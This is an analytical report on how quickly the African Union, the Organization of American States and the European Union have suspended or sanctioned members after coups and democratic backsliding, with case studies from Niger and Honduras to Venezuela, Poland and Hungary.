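Leaving out the Central African Republic in 2003, which came before the PSC, and Ivory Coast in 2010, where the president had lost an election and stayed, 21 cases remain. The median interval from takeover to decision is two days, and the range is one to 56 days. In 17 of the 21 cases the PSC decided within a week. Counting to the announcement raises the median to three days. (A coup that runs past midnight can have either of two dates, but shifting such cases by a day doesn't change either median.)

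The figures leave out takeovers that the AU never punished, because those have no interval to measure. An organization that suspended only the easy cases would therefore look very fast in a table like this.

The AU seems to have suspended no additional countries in 2026. The one coup attempt that drew wide attention, in Niger on 29 August, failed after several hours of fighting in the capital. Youssouf condemned it three days later, according to AFP's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026). The attempt was against a junta that the AU itself had suspended three years earlier for taking power by force. An attempt in Benin in December 2025 also failed, after Nigeria and ECOWAS sent forces to help the government.

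### Why Niger took weeks in 2023

Soldiers detained Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. The PSC met two days later, about as fast as usual, but gave the soldiers 15 days to return to their barracks instead of suspending Niger. The deadline passed on 12 August. The PSC met again on 14 August and decided to suspend Niger, but it did not publish the decision until 22 August, 27 days after the coup.

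The ambassadors agreed that a coup had happened but disagreed about ECOWAS's proposed response. On 30 July, ECOWAS had given the junta one week, about half the time the AU had allowed, and threatened to use force. The Institute for Security Studies notes that the PSC did not support an intervention. The PSC's communiqués after coups ordinarily endorse whatever the regional bloc has done, but many ambassadors opposed this military plan, so they only took note of it and asked the Commission to study its implications.

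Gabon's army removed President Ali Bongo on 30 August, eight days after the AU published the Niger decision, and the PSC suspended Gabon the next day. Nobody was proposing to invade Gabon, and the PSC could evidently still act within a day when it only had to decide whether to suspend.

### When the AU waits

The PSC had used an ultimatum before, in Burkina Faso in 2014. After a popular uprising drove President Blaise Compaoré from office and an officer took his place, the PSC gave the army two weeks to hand power to civilians. The army did so, and Burkina Faso was not suspended. This case is the best argument for reading Article 25 literally and trying diplomacy first.

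In Sudan, the army removed Omar al-Bashir on 11 April 2019 after months of mass protests. The African Union's Peace and Security Council (PSC) gave the generals about two weeks to hand power to civilians, then another 60 days. On 3 June, security forces attacked a protest camp in Khartoum and killed more than a hundred people. The PSC suspended Sudan on 6 June, roughly three weeks before its own deadline. It readmitted the country in September, after the generals and civilians formed a joint government.

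The extension did nothing to speed up the civilian rule the protesters had asked for, and the generals spent the extra weeks holding on to power. The argument for waiting was that the protesters had wanted Bashir gone and that Bashir, who had himself taken power in a coup, was hardly the elected president the Lomé Declaration protects. In October 2021 the generals dissolved the joint government, and this time the PSC suspended Sudan in a day.

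Sudan was still suspended in October 2026, and its foreign minister, Mohi-Eddin Salem, was still contesting the decision. In allAfrica's *AU Commission Chairperson Expected to Visit Sudan to Discuss Membership* (2026), a story from Sudan's state news agency, Salem argues that the AU acted hastily, that General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan had only corrected an untenable situation, and that the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, later resigned of his own accord, leaving the suspension without a legal basis. The argument is not strong, since soldiers had arrested Hamdok and he resigned more than two months after the coup, but the AU had accepted a very similar one in Zimbabwe.

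### Zimbabwe and Chad

In Zimbabwe, soldiers confined President Robert Mugabe to his house on 15 November 2017, and a general announced on television that this was not a military takeover. Alpha Condé, Guinea's president and the AU's rotating chair, said it looked like a coup. Mugabe resigned on 21 November as parliament was starting to impeach him. The chairperson of the AU Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, welcomed the resignation, and the PSC never suspended Zimbabwe.

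The AU could cite Mugabe's signed resignation letter, a parliamentary procedure and very large, happy crowds. Its southern African members had no wish to bring him back. Critics answer that a president does not resign freely under military pressure, and that the legal steps came only after the army had decided the outcome. Constantino Chiwenga, the general who commanded the operation, became vice-president before the end of the year. Officers elsewhere could see that the wording of the first broadcast mattered, and that it helped to leave parliament open and get the president to sign a resignation letter.

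President Idriss Déby of Chad died on 20 April 2021, apparently of wounds from a battle with rebels. Under the constitution, the head of the National Assembly should have taken over and held elections within 45 to 90 days. Instead, a council of officers led by Déby's son, Mahamat, dissolved the assembly, suspended the constitution and gave itself 18 months in power, with an option to extend.

The PSC expressed "serious concern" and sent a fact-finding mission. On 14 May it decided not to suspend Chad and accepted the 18-month plan. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU reneges on its stance against coups d'état*, the PSC gave security as its reason, because Chad had been at the forefront of the fight against jihadist groups in the Sahel and around Lake Chad and stood between the rest of the region and the disorder in Libya. The PSC's conditions were that the officers could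 not extend the transition or stand in the election that ended it.

The PSC has suspended countries where soldiers decided who took power after a president died. It suspended Togo in 2005, after the army replaced the dead president with his son, and Guinea in 2008, after a captain took over within hours of the president's death. These precedents weaken the argument that Chad was different because its president was already dead, so nobody overthrew an elected government.

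The security argument has a similar problem. Mali was also fighting jihadists, with Chadian soldiers among the United Nations peacekeepers there, yet the PSC suspended Mali on 1 June 2021, 18 days after it had spared Chad. Chad probably benefited from having an army that was more useful to its neighbours than Mali's was. Critics also noted that Faki, whose Commission briefs the PSC, was a former prime minister of Chad, though that doesn't prove he swayed the vote. The Institute for Security Studies wrote in 2026 that the PSC had "consistently suspended" offending members during the coups of 2019 to 2025, even though it had condemned the Chad decision at the time.

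### Presidents who extend their own terms

The fifth event in Article 23 of the charter, an abusive constitutional amendment, has never led to a suspension. Guinea is the clearest case. President Condé put a new constitution to a referendum in March 2020 and used it to run for a third term that October. The AU did not suspend Guinea for this, but the PSC suspended it five days after soldiers overthrew Condé in September 2021. The AU also did not suspend Tunisia after its president, Kais Saied, froze parliament and took over its powers in July 2021, a self-coup by most definitions.

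Some of the difficulty is legal. The PSC's power to impose sanctions refers to the Lomé Declaration, which lists only the first four events. The charter also allows amendments that rest on a "national consensus, obtained if need be, through referendum", and a president who controls the state can usually win a referendum. To call such a vote a breach, an ambassador would have to show that it was unfair, and there is no agreed test for that.

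The rest of the explanation is political, since several of the presidents who would have to back such a suspension have removed or reset their own term limits. The AU did act against one incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast, in December 2010, but he had lost an election, according to the country's electoral commission and the United Nations. That gave the PSC a definite event to respond to, much like a coup.

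The Institute for Security Studies argues that this gap undermines the rule against coups, because leaders who tamper with elections and constitutions lose legitimacy and give soldiers an opening to seize power. Condé's fall fits that account. Soldiers also make this argument, mostly in bad faith.

### Coup leaders who became presidents

The charter bars coup leaders from standing for election, which should stop them from returning to the AU as elected presidents, but two returned this way when the ban was new or not yet in force. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz led Mauritania's 2008 coup and won the 2009 election, and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who removed Egypt's president in 2013, was elected in 2014. The AU readmitted both countries, and each man later chaired it for a year.

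In the three most recent tests the ban has failed each time.

In Chad, the officers broke both of the PSC's conditions. They extended the transition by two years in October 2022, and Mahamat Déby stood for president in May 2024 and won. The PSC had never suspended Chad, and it did not do so after these breaches.

Gabon's coup leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, won the presidential election in a landslide on 12 April 2025. The African Union's Peace and Security Council readmitted Gabon on 30 April, three days before his inauguration, ending a 20-month suspension.

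Guinea's suspension lasted more than four years. The coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, won the presidential election of 28 December 2025, and the PSC lifted the suspension on 22 January 2026. Youssouf had advised it to do so, telling the ambassadors that Guinea had effectively returned to constitutional order because it had a new constitution and had held a presidential election, according to the African Union's *AUC Chairperson informed AU Peace and Security Council members* (2026). Guinea had still not held legislative elections, and the PSC only asked for them to take place in good time. In its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1325 (2026)* (2026), the PSC congratulated Doumbouya on his victory and asked an AU centre in Cairo to address the root causes of "the September 2021 unconstitutional change of government", which he had led.

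The PSC justified Guinea's return under Article 26 and did not mention the ban in Article 25. The two articles conflict if a coup leader wins an election, because the state then has an elected president whom the charter bars from office. The PSC could keep such a state suspended for as long as the winner stays in office, perhaps for decades, and lose its remaining contact with the government. So far it has always readmitted the state instead, which shows future juntas how to keep power and still get a suspension lifted.

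Some African leaders dislike the result. President João Lourenço of Angola warned at the end of his term as AU chair against "whitewashing" coups through elections. Members could enforce the ban earlier, while the coup leader still needs something from them, for example by refusing to send observers to an election in which he is running. In Guinea, however, the AU sent a mission to observe the vote.

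The PSC has tried to keep some influence over suspended governments through informal meetings, which its ambassadors have held with them since April 2023. The governments had complained that nobody heard them at the formal sessions. The 18th round took place in February 2026. Diplomats on both sides told the Institute for Security Studies that the meetings were frank and useful for following the transitions. Over the same period, Mali and Burkina Faso postponed elections they had agreed with the AU, and some of the juntas refused to let AU officials into the country.

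## How fast has the Organization of American States used its Democratic Charter?

The OAS suspended Honduras under its Democratic Charter six days after the June 2009 coup. As of December 2026, it seems never to have suspended another member under the Charter. Its members argued for years over Venezuela and Nicaragua, where elected governments were dismantling democracy, but never voted on suspending either country. Both governments gave notice to leave before the other members had decided whether to suspend them.

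### The ten-day deadline

In June 1991, when much of Latin America had only recently emerged from military rule, the OAS set itself a time limit for responding to interruptions of democracy. *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991), usually called Resolution 1080, requires the Secretary General to call the Permanent Council together immediately after a "sudden or irregular interruption" of the democratic process or of an elected government's rule. The Council, made up of ambassadors from all the member states, meets in Washington to examine the situation and can call in the foreign ministers or the General Assembly. All of this must happen within ten days.

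The resolution required a meeting within ten days, but it didn't require a decision in that time. The ministers could adopt whatever decisions they thought appropriate, though the resolution gave them no power to suspend member states. The OAS used the resolution after the Haitian coup of 1991 and the Guatemalan self-coup of 1993, among other cases. In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori closed the congress with the army's help on 5 April 1992, and the foreign ministers met eight days later, on 13 April. Fujimori promised them elections for a new congress and stayed in office until 2000.

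Later in 1992 the members agreed to amend the OAS's founding treaty so that they could suspend a state, but the amendment came into force only in 1997. It applies when someone has overthrown a democratic government "by force", which fits a military coup much better than a power grab by an elected president like Fujimori. After Fujimori fell from power, Peru's new government proposed a broader instrument, and the members adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter in Lima on 11 September 2001.

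### What Articles 17 to 22 require

The OAS put the Charter's procedure into six short articles. Under Article 17, a government that thinks its own democratic process or legitimate exercise of power is at risk can ask the Secretary General or the Permanent Council for help. Nobody has to establish that the danger is real.

Article 18 allows the Secretary General or the Council to act first, for example by sending a mission, when events "may affect" democracy in a member state, but only with the government's prior consent. The Secretary General then reports to the Council, which collectively assesses the situation and can take decisions.

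Article 20 does not require the affected government's consent. Any member state, or the Secretary General, can ask for an immediate Council meeting if there has been an unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime that "seriously impairs the democratic order". The Council can try diplomacy. If that fails, or if the matter is too urgent, it must immediately call a special session of the General Assembly.

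To suspend the state under Article 21, the special session must find that there has been an unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order and that diplomacy has failed. Two thirds of the member states must then vote in favour. The suspension takes effect immediately, and diplomacy continues. Lifting it under Article 22 requires another two-thirds vote, once the situation that led to it "has been resolved".

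The word "immediately" appears several times in these articles, but none of them specifies a number of days. This makes the Charter looser on timing than the 1991 resolution.

The two-thirds share is of all members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Sources differ on how many votes that requires. The Human Rights Foundation put the threshold at 23 of 34 states when it pressed for action on Venezuela in 2016, while *OAS. Resolution on Venezuela Reaffirms Hemispheric Role of the Organization*, from Argentina's Foreign Ministry, gives it as 24. The difference is probably whether Cuba is counted. The OAS excluded Cuba's government in 1962 and revoked the decision in 2009, but Cuba has never returned, so the organization formally has 35 members and only 34 take part. Rounded up, two thirds is 23 votes with 34 members and 24 with 35.

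### "Interruption" and "alteration"

The Charter does not define "interruption" or "alteration." An interruption usually means a sudden break, such as soldiers removing a president. An alteration usually means that an elected government keeps the institutions in place but changes how they work, for example by packing a court or stripping a parliament of its powers.

Article 19 treats an alteration and an interruption of the democratic order alike. Either one is an "insurmountable obstacle" to the government's participation in OAS bodies while it lasts. But Article 20, which provides for emergency debate, mentions only an alteration, and Article 21, which provides for suspension, mentions only an interruption. On a literal reading, members could hold an emergency debate about a president who had severely weakened the courts, but could not suspend the state unless they found that the damage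 amounted to an interruption. The Human Rights Foundation reads the articles together and thinks either finding is enough for suspension.

In practice, members have not applied the wording strictly. In 2009 they called the Honduran coup both an "alteration" and an "interruption" in a single resolution, and still suspended the country. The distinction doesn't prevent a determined majority from acting, though a reluctant government can use it as a respectable argument against acting.

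### Venezuela, April 2002

The Charter's first test came seven months after its adoption. Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez in the early hours of 12 April 2002, and a businessman, Pedro Carmona, swore himself in and dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court. The Permanent Council condemned the takeover on 13 April and called a special session of the General Assembly for 18 April. The OAS had reacted within two days, about as fast as it could, but soldiers loyal to Chávez returned him to power on 14 April, before the General Assembly met.

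### Honduras in six days

President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a non-binding vote for 28 June 2009 on whether to hold a later referendum on calling an assembly to rewrite the constitution. The courts ruled the vote illegal. Zelaya dismissed the head of the armed forces for refusing to help with it, but the Supreme Court reinstated him the next day.

On 26 June 2009, the OAS Permanent Council agreed to a request from Zelaya's government for help under Article 17. In *Situation in Honduras* (2009), the Council called on everyone involved to respect the rule of law and told the Secretary General, José Miguel Insulza, to send a commission urgently, but the coup happened before the commission could arrive.

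At five in the morning on 28 June 2009, soldiers stormed the residence of Honduras's president, Zelaya, and flew him to Costa Rica. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Honduras* describes a power cut of at least five hours that kept radio and television from reporting the events. Congress heard a resignation letter, which Zelaya immediately disowned, and then voted to replace him with its own president, Roberto Micheletti. The OAS Permanent Council met the same day. In *CP/RES. 953 (1700/09)* (2009), it condemned the coup, demanded Zelaya's unconditional return to office, said it would not recognize any government that came out of the coup, and called the General Assembly for 30 June.

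On 1 July 2009, a day after it opened, the Assembly adopted the *Resolution on the Political Crisis in Honduras*, which gave Insulza 72 hours to get Zelaya reinstated. If he failed, the Assembly would suspend Honduras under Article 21.

On 3 July, Insulza went to Tegucigalpa, the capital, but made no progress. Micheletti's government announced that it was leaving the OAS. The announcement had no effect because the OAS didn't recognize his government.

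On 4 July 2009, the OAS General Assembly voted 33 to 0 to suspend Honduras with immediate effect. The Assembly recorded in *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate* (2009) that diplomacy had been unsuccessful.

The OAS suspended Honduras six days after Zelaya's removal. It recognized the coup within a few hours, and the suspension took effect as soon as members voted for it. About half the time in between went to a 72-hour ultimatum, which members needed so that they could say diplomacy had failed.

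The case was less clear than the vote suggests. All 15 Supreme Court judges, the chief prosecutor and most of Congress defended Zelaya's removal. Civilians stayed in charge, and Micheletti was next in the constitutional line of succession. In *Honduras*, the law professor Doug Cassel (2009) thinks the case would have been debatable if the treaty's phrase about overthrow by force had been the only rule. He still finds a clear breach, because the Honduran constitution forbids expelling a citizen, Congress had no evident power to depose a president, and nobody gave Zelaya a hearing.

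Cassel argues more generally that the Charter commits each state to obey its own constitution, so its neighbours sometimes have to judge whether it has. He thinks they should defer to local authorities when the constitutional question is close, and act when the breach is clear and its effect undemocratic. That approach works when a president is forced onto a plane, but it is harder to apply to a government that has filled the supreme court with allies, because the court can make nearly any question look close.

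### Why Zelaya never returned to office

Zelaya's term was due to end on 27 January 2010, and an election was already scheduled for November 2009, so Micheletti only had to stay in power for seven months.

Micheletti was under heavy pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010* reports that international lenders withheld about $485 million in loans and transfers, European donors suspended about $93 million in budget support, and the United States terminated nearly $33 million in aid. Venezuela, which had supplied half of Honduras's oil imports, stopped deliveries. No country recognized Micheletti's government, but he cut the central budget by a tenth and stayed in power.

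Mediation took up much of the time left to restore Zelaya to office. In July, President Óscar Arias of Costa Rica proposed a settlement that would have reinstated him, but Micheletti's side rejected it. Zelaya secretly returned to Honduras on 21 September and took refuge in the Brazilian embassy. On 30 October he and Micheletti signed an accord that left his reinstatement to a vote in Congress, which didn't take place until 2 December, three days after the election. JURIST's *Honduras congress rejects Zelaya reinstatement* (2009) reported that Congress refused to let him serve the last weeks of his term. By then the United States had said it would support the election with or without the accord, and Micheletti's opponents were no longer united.

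The election's winner, Porfirio Lobo, took office on the day Zelaya's term ran out, but Honduras remained suspended for 16 months after Micheletti left power. Lobo and Zelaya signed an agreement on 22 May 2011 that let Zelaya come home, and he returned six days later, according to the BBC's *OAS lifts Honduras suspension after Zelaya agreement*. The Assembly readmitted Honduras on 1 June by 32 votes to 1, with Ecuador against, according to the VOA's *Honduras Readmitted to OAS* (2011). In its resolution, which Honduras's ambassador Flores Flake (2011) forwarded to the United Nations in *Identical letters dated 15 July 2011 from the Permanent Representative of Honduras*, the Assembly welcomed the agreement. It had demanded Zelaya's return to the presidency in 2009, but almost 23 months later it accepted his return to the country instead.

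### Who can ask for help

Article 17 allows "the government of a member state" to ask the OAS for help. In practice, this means the president, because the executive appoints the ambassador who represents the state at the OAS. Zelaya could therefore request help, but the Honduran Supreme Court and Congress, which believed that he was the danger to the constitution, could not.

This rule is poorly suited to backsliding, which is usually the president's doing. A president can also invoke the Charter for protection. In October 2022 Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, who was facing a hostile congress and several criminal investigations, asked the OAS for help under Articles 17 and 18. The Permanent Council sent a high-level group, which reported on 1 December and recommended a political truce. On 7 December Castillo attempted a self-coup, announcing on television that he was dissolving Congress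 and would rule by decree. Congress removed him within hours, and police arrested him.

Article 18 has the same weakness, since the government has to agree to the visit. Otherwise, a court, a parliament or an opposition party has to rely on Article 20, which requires another member state or the Secretary General to ask on its behalf, and governments rarely choose to accuse a neighbour.

Secretaries General have also differed in how they use the Charter. The Human Rights Foundation says that it asked Insulza for almost a decade to invoke the Charter against Venezuela and similar governments, and that he replied that he had no power to do so. The Foundation seems right on the text alone, because Article 20 lets the Secretary General call a meeting, though he can do no more than that. Since member states elect him, he has good reasons not to call a meeting when he expects to lose the vote.

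### Venezuela from 2016

Venezuela's opposition won control of the National Assembly in December 2015, but the Supreme Court and the electoral council, both loyal to President Nicolás Maduro, regularly blocked the Assembly's decisions. The opposition appealed to the OAS for support, AS/COA reported. Luis Almagro, who had succeeded Insulza in 2015, took up the case on 30 May 2016 with a report under Article 20.

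The Council met within hours over Honduras, but its meeting on Venezuela came on 23 June, 24 days after Almagro requested it. The members first disputed whether he could present his report. Venezuela's foreign minister, Delcy Rodríguez, objected that no independent experts had worked on the report and that it would set a dangerous precedent, according to the Eurasia Review's *Mixed Message At The OAS*. Twenty states voted to hear Almagro, 12 voted against and two abstained. Earlier that day he had met privately with the National Assembly's president, Henry Ramos Allup, according to the Venezuela Blog. Maduro's side held Venezuela's seat on the Council. The members heard the report but did not vote on it.

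Almagro sent member states an update in a letter dated 14 March 2017 (OAS, 2017). On 29 March, Venezuela's Supreme Court issued a ruling taking over the National Assembly's powers, which gave member states a definite event to respond to, as a report could not. The court partly reversed itself on 1 April after an outcry at home and abroad. Bolivia, an ally of Maduro, took over the Council's rotating chair on the morning of 3 April and called off the meeting planned for that afternoon. The other members met anyway, with the ambassador of Honduras presiding.

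The OAS found in its *Resolution on the recent events in Venezuela* (2017) that the court's rulings were "an alteration of the constitutional order" (quoted in Villagrán Sandoval, 2017). There was no formal vote. Juez, in *OAS Declares “a Violation of the Constitutional Order” in Venezuela*, counted 23 delegations in the room, four of which abstained, and *The OAS and Venezuela's Supreme Court Saga* reports that 19 states supported the text.

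The finding came ten months after Almagro's first report but only five days after the court's ruling, about as quickly as the OAS had suspended Honduras.

On 26 April the Council voted to convene the foreign ministers, and Venezuela announced that it would leave. Rodríguez had threatened this, and said that the OAS meant to "intervene and take custody of our country", as DW's *Venezuela to quit OAS regional bloc* (2017) reported. Under the OAS's founding treaty, a state remains a member for two years after giving notice, so the others had until April 2019 to act while Venezuela was still a member.

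In June 2017, OAS ministers voted on a mild joint statement on Venezuela, which its drafters had already softened to win over the country's allies. It got 20 of the 23 votes it needed, Gulf Times reported. A proposal to send regional mediators also fell short, according to DW's *Call for international action on Venezuela* (2017).

The OAS came closest to suspending Venezuela on 5 June 2018, two weeks after Maduro's re-election, when its General Assembly adopted the *Resolution on the Situation in Venezuela* (2018). The resolution denied that the election was legitimate and opened the way to using the Charter. It needed 18 votes, according to B'nai B'rith, and got 19, with 11 abstentions and four votes against, which WOLA (2018) listed as Venezuela, Bolivia, Dominica and Saint Vincent. The Caracas Chronicles' *Waving the Flag* (2018) pointed out that suspension would have taken 24 votes, five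 more than the resolution received.

The real gap was probably wider. Jamaica voted for the resolution and still called any move to suspend Venezuela premature.

In January 2019 the Council voted, again with 19 in favour, not to recognize Maduro's new term. Eighteen states agreed in April to seat an envoy chosen by the opposition-led National Assembly. Maduro's government considered itself out of the OAS when its two-year notice period ended later that month, but the opposition had cancelled the notice and the OAS went on counting Venezuela as a member. The members had in effect got around the two-thirds rule by replacing Maduro's ambassador through a simple majority vote. This took them nearly three years from Almagro's first report, and Maduro stayed in power.

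### The non-intervention objection

Many of the governments that abstained on Venezuela were worried about the OAS telling a member how to govern itself, not defending Maduro. That worry is serious in a region where the United States has repeatedly invaded countries and backed coups. These governments can also cite the OAS's *Charter of the Organization of American States* (2013), which lists promoting democracy as an aim, with "due respect for the principle of nonintervention".

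After the Council met on 3 April 2017, Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the OAS, argued that it no longer had any basis for discussing Venezuela. He reads both the OAS Charter and the Democratic Charter as forbidding interference in a member's internal affairs without its permission. In his view, the Venezuelan court's ruling had created a brief exception, which ended when the court reversed the ruling.

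Under the first article of the Democratic Charter, the peoples of the Americas have a right to democracy, and their governments must promote and defend it. The members, including Venezuela, adopted that article unanimously. *In Defense of Democracy*, by Lagos and Rudy, concludes that this formerly domestic right is now also an "external collective right", which gives other states a legitimate interest in it.

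The procedure also counts against Sanders. The drafters required "prior consent" in Article 18 but not in Article 20, which would be odd if every discussion needed permission. A suspended state also keeps its territory, laws and government, and loses only its part in an organization whose rules it accepted. His argument is stronger on the facts of that week, because it is fair to ask whether an alteration still exists if a court withdraws the offending ruling after three days. Most members thought it did, because the National Assembly still couldn't legislate in practice.

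The legal reply doesn't address the suspicion that strong states will choose the targets. The members agreed easily on Honduras, where an elected president was asking for their help. Small Caribbean states found it much harder to vote against Venezuela's government, which was telling them to stay out. They had bought Venezuelan oil on easy terms for years, and they remembered the American invasion of Grenada.

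### Nicaragua from 2018

When the Assembly voted on Venezuela in June 2018, protesters in Nicaragua had blocked about 70% of the country's roads, according to a local report cited by the Latin America Daily Briefing (2018). The protests had begun on 18 April over cuts to social security. President Daniel Ortega's police and armed supporters killed more than 300 people over the following months.

The Permanent Council condemned the violence in Nicaragua on 18 July 2018 and asked for early elections. In December, OAS Secretary General Luis Almagro announced that he was invoking the Charter. In June 2019 the General Assembly gave a new commission 75 days to try diplomacy, but President Daniel Ortega wouldn't let its members into the country. The commission reported in November 2019 that there had been an alteration of the constitutional regime under Article 20. It recommended a special session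 of the Assembly, which the member states did not hold. In October 2020 they asked Ortega for electoral reforms by the following May. In mid-2021 Ortega jailed the people who wanted to run against him, and he won the election on 7 November.

On 12 November 2021 the Assembly declared that Nicaragua's election had no democratic legitimacy and told the Permanent Council to finish assessing the situation by the end of the month. Nicaragua gave notice on 19 November that it would leave the OAS.

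| Date | State | What the vote was about | Votes in favour | Short of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Jun 2016 | Venezuela | Hearing Almagro's report | 20 | 4 |
| 3 Apr 2017 | Venezuela | Finding an alteration | 19 (no formal vote) | 5 |
| Jun 2017 | Venezuela | Joint statement by ministers | 20 | 4 |
| 5 Jun 2018 | Venezuela | Rejecting Maduro's re-election | 19 | 5 |
| 10 Jan 2019 | Venezuela | Not recognizing his new term | 19 | 5 |
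| 18 Jul 2018 | Nicaragua | Condemning the violence | 21 | 3 |
| 28 Jun 2019 | Nicaragua | Setting up the commission | 20 | 4 |
| 21 Oct 2020 | Nicaragua | Asking for electoral reforms | 20 | 4 |
| 20 Oct 2021 | Nicaragua | Demanding the release of prisoners | 26 | – |
| 12 Nov 2021 | Nicaragua | Rejecting Ortega's re-election | 25 | – |

None of these votes was on suspension, so the last column shows only how far short each majority would have fallen if the same states had voted to suspend. There were never enough votes to suspend Venezuela, but there may have been enough to suspend Nicaragua by the autumn of 2021, three and a half years after the first killings.

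Nicaragua's notice of withdrawal didn't rule out a suspension either, since the country remained a member until 19 November 2023 and the others could have voted to suspend it at any time before then. They probably saw little point in suspending a country that was already leaving, and some of the 25 might not have voted for suspension. In April 2022 Ortega expelled the OAS's staff and seized its office in Managua.

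Both governments easily escaped the procedure by leaving the OAS. Micheletti had tried to leave in 2009 and failed only because nobody recognized his government. An elected president who dismantles a democracy still heads the recognized government, so the OAS has to accept his withdrawal letter.

### Guatemala's transition and the record to 2026

In Guatemala, the OAS began work before anyone had seized power. Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, unexpectedly reached the presidential runoff in June 2023. On 12 July, a judge suspended his party at the request of prosecutors. He won the runoff on 20 August, and prosecutors spent the rest of the year trying to overturn the result, at one point seizing the original tally sheets.

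Arévalo faced another form of the invocation problem, because he needed protection but couldn't use Article 17 until he became president in January. The outgoing president, Alejandro Giammattei, helped by letting the OAS in. Its observers had watched the vote and could vouch for the count, and Almagro attended talks on the handover. When prosecutors declared the election void on 8 December, the OAS secretariat called it an attempted coup the same day. On 14 January 2024, opponents in Congress delayed the inauguration for hours. Almagro, in the capital for the ceremony, read a statement from the foreign delegations urging Congress to hand over power, and Arévalo took the oath shortly after midnight.

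The OAS deserves only part of the credit. Indigenous organizations had blocked roads for weeks to defend the election result, and the United States had revoked the visas of more than 100 members of Guatemala's Congress. But the OAS acted quickly, and it did not need the 24 votes required to suspend a member because no one had proposed a suspension.

The OAS returned to its earlier pattern with Venezuela in 2024. After Maduro claimed victory in the election of 28 July without publishing the results by polling station, the Permanent Council voted on 31 July on a resolution asking him to publish them. It received 17 votes, one short of the 18 it needed, with none against, 11 abstentions and five absences. The Council adopted a similar text by consensus on 16 August, by which time Maduro's police had arrested more than a thousand people.

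In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party controls nearly every seat in the legislature. In a single day, 31 July 2025, the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six. This looks like a clear case for at least a debate under Article 20, but no member state seems to have asked for one, and neither did Albert Ramdin, who had replaced Almagro two months earlier. Bukele is very popular at home, and the US government publicly defended the change.

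On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, captured Maduro and flew him to New York to stand trial. Vice-president Delcy Rodríguez, who had announced Venezuela's departure from the OAS in 2017, took over as acting president. The Permanent Council met three days after the attack. The Democratic Charter has no article covering the removal of a ruler by another member state. The ambassadors disagreed about whether to condemn or welcome the operation, and they adopted no resolution.

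## Why did the European Union's Article 7 proceedings last for years?

The European Union's Article 7 proceedings lasted for years because the member governments never held the first vote, and the treaty sets no deadline for it. The case against Poland ran from December 2017 to May 2024. The case against Hungary began in September 2018 and was still open in December 2026. In both countries voters removed the government before the EU had issued even a formal warning. The EU acted much faster when it used narrower powers. Its judges, who can rule only on the law before them, once acted within 17 days, and its members took under eight months to suspend billions of euros of Hungary's EU funding under a rule that covers only the budget.

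### Three stages and three majorities

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union protects the values listed in Article 2, including democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The member states introduced it in the Treaty of Amsterdam, which came into force in 1999, and added the warning stage in the Treaty of Nice.

| Stage | Who can start it | Who decides | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach, Article 7(1) | A third of the member states, the European Commission or the European Parliament | Ministers in the Council, with Parliament's consent | Four fifths, now 21 of 26 |
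| Serious and persistent breach, Article 7(2) | A third of the member states or the Commission | National leaders in the European Council, with Parliament's consent | Unanimity |
| Suspension of rights, Article 7(3) | Possible once leaders have found a breach | Ministers in the Council | 19 of 26, with 65% of their population |

The accused government does not vote, so the total is 26 member states instead of 27. Parliament's consent requires two thirds of the votes cast.

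The first stage can lead only to a finding of clear risk, which is a warning and carries no penalty. Ministers must hear the accused government before they vote, and they can also send it recommendations. The finding and any recommendations need a four-fifths majority, so six unwilling governments can block either. The second stage requires unanimity among national leaders, so a single government can block it. Ministers can vote to take away the state's vote only after the leaders have agreed, although this final decision needs the smallest majority of the three.

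Under the treaty, ministers or leaders "may" act at each stage, with no deadline. European Movement Ireland (2025) notes that there is no legal limit on the number of hearings or the length of the procedure, and that ministers themselves set the rules for hearings. They can therefore keep a case open indefinitely without deciding anything.

### Poland from 2015 to 2024

Law and Justice (PiS) won Poland's election in October 2015 and soon moved against the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down laws. On 2 December the party's deputies elected five judges to the Tribunal, although the previous parliament had already lawfully filled three of the seats. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reacted quickly, opening talks with the government on 13 January 2016 under a procedure it had devised two years earlier for problems that did not yet call for Article 7.

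The Commission took six weeks to recognize the problem, then spent nearly two years in talks trying to persuade Warsaw to address it, and sent three sets of recommendations. Meanwhile, PiS gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges, and lowered the retirement age for the Supreme Court. The Commission triggered Article 7 on 20 December 2017.

Ministers questioned Poland's government three times in 2018 and not again until June 2021, and they never voted on the case. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had promised to veto any sanctions against Poland, and Poland's governing party, PiS, offered Hungary the same protection, so everyone knew that the second stage would be blocked. Ministers could still have voted to issue a warning under the first stage, but without a credible threat of sanctions to support it.

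PiS came first again in the October 2023 election but lost its majority, and in December Donald Tusk became prime minister, leading a coalition. His justice minister presented a plan for restoring the courts in February 2024. The Commission withdrew its case on 29 May, less than six months after Tusk took office. The Commission was relying partly on promises, because the main laws in the plan had not come into force and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, could still veto them.

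### Hungary: nine hearings and no vote

Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Its media law of 21 December 2010 gave wide powers over broadcasters and the press to a regulator whose members the party had chosen. In 2011 it passed a new constitution and a law that forced judges to retire at 62 instead of 70.

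The European Parliament criticized all this at length in July 2013, but it did not tell its civil liberties committee to draft a case under Article 7 until May 2017. Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green, wrote the report, and Parliament adopted it on 12 September 2018 by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. Hungary went to court because Parliament had not counted the abstentions as votes. Counting them would have reduced the majority to 64.6%, just under the two thirds required. The Court of Justice ruled in June 2021 that abstentions did not count, so the proceedings were valid.

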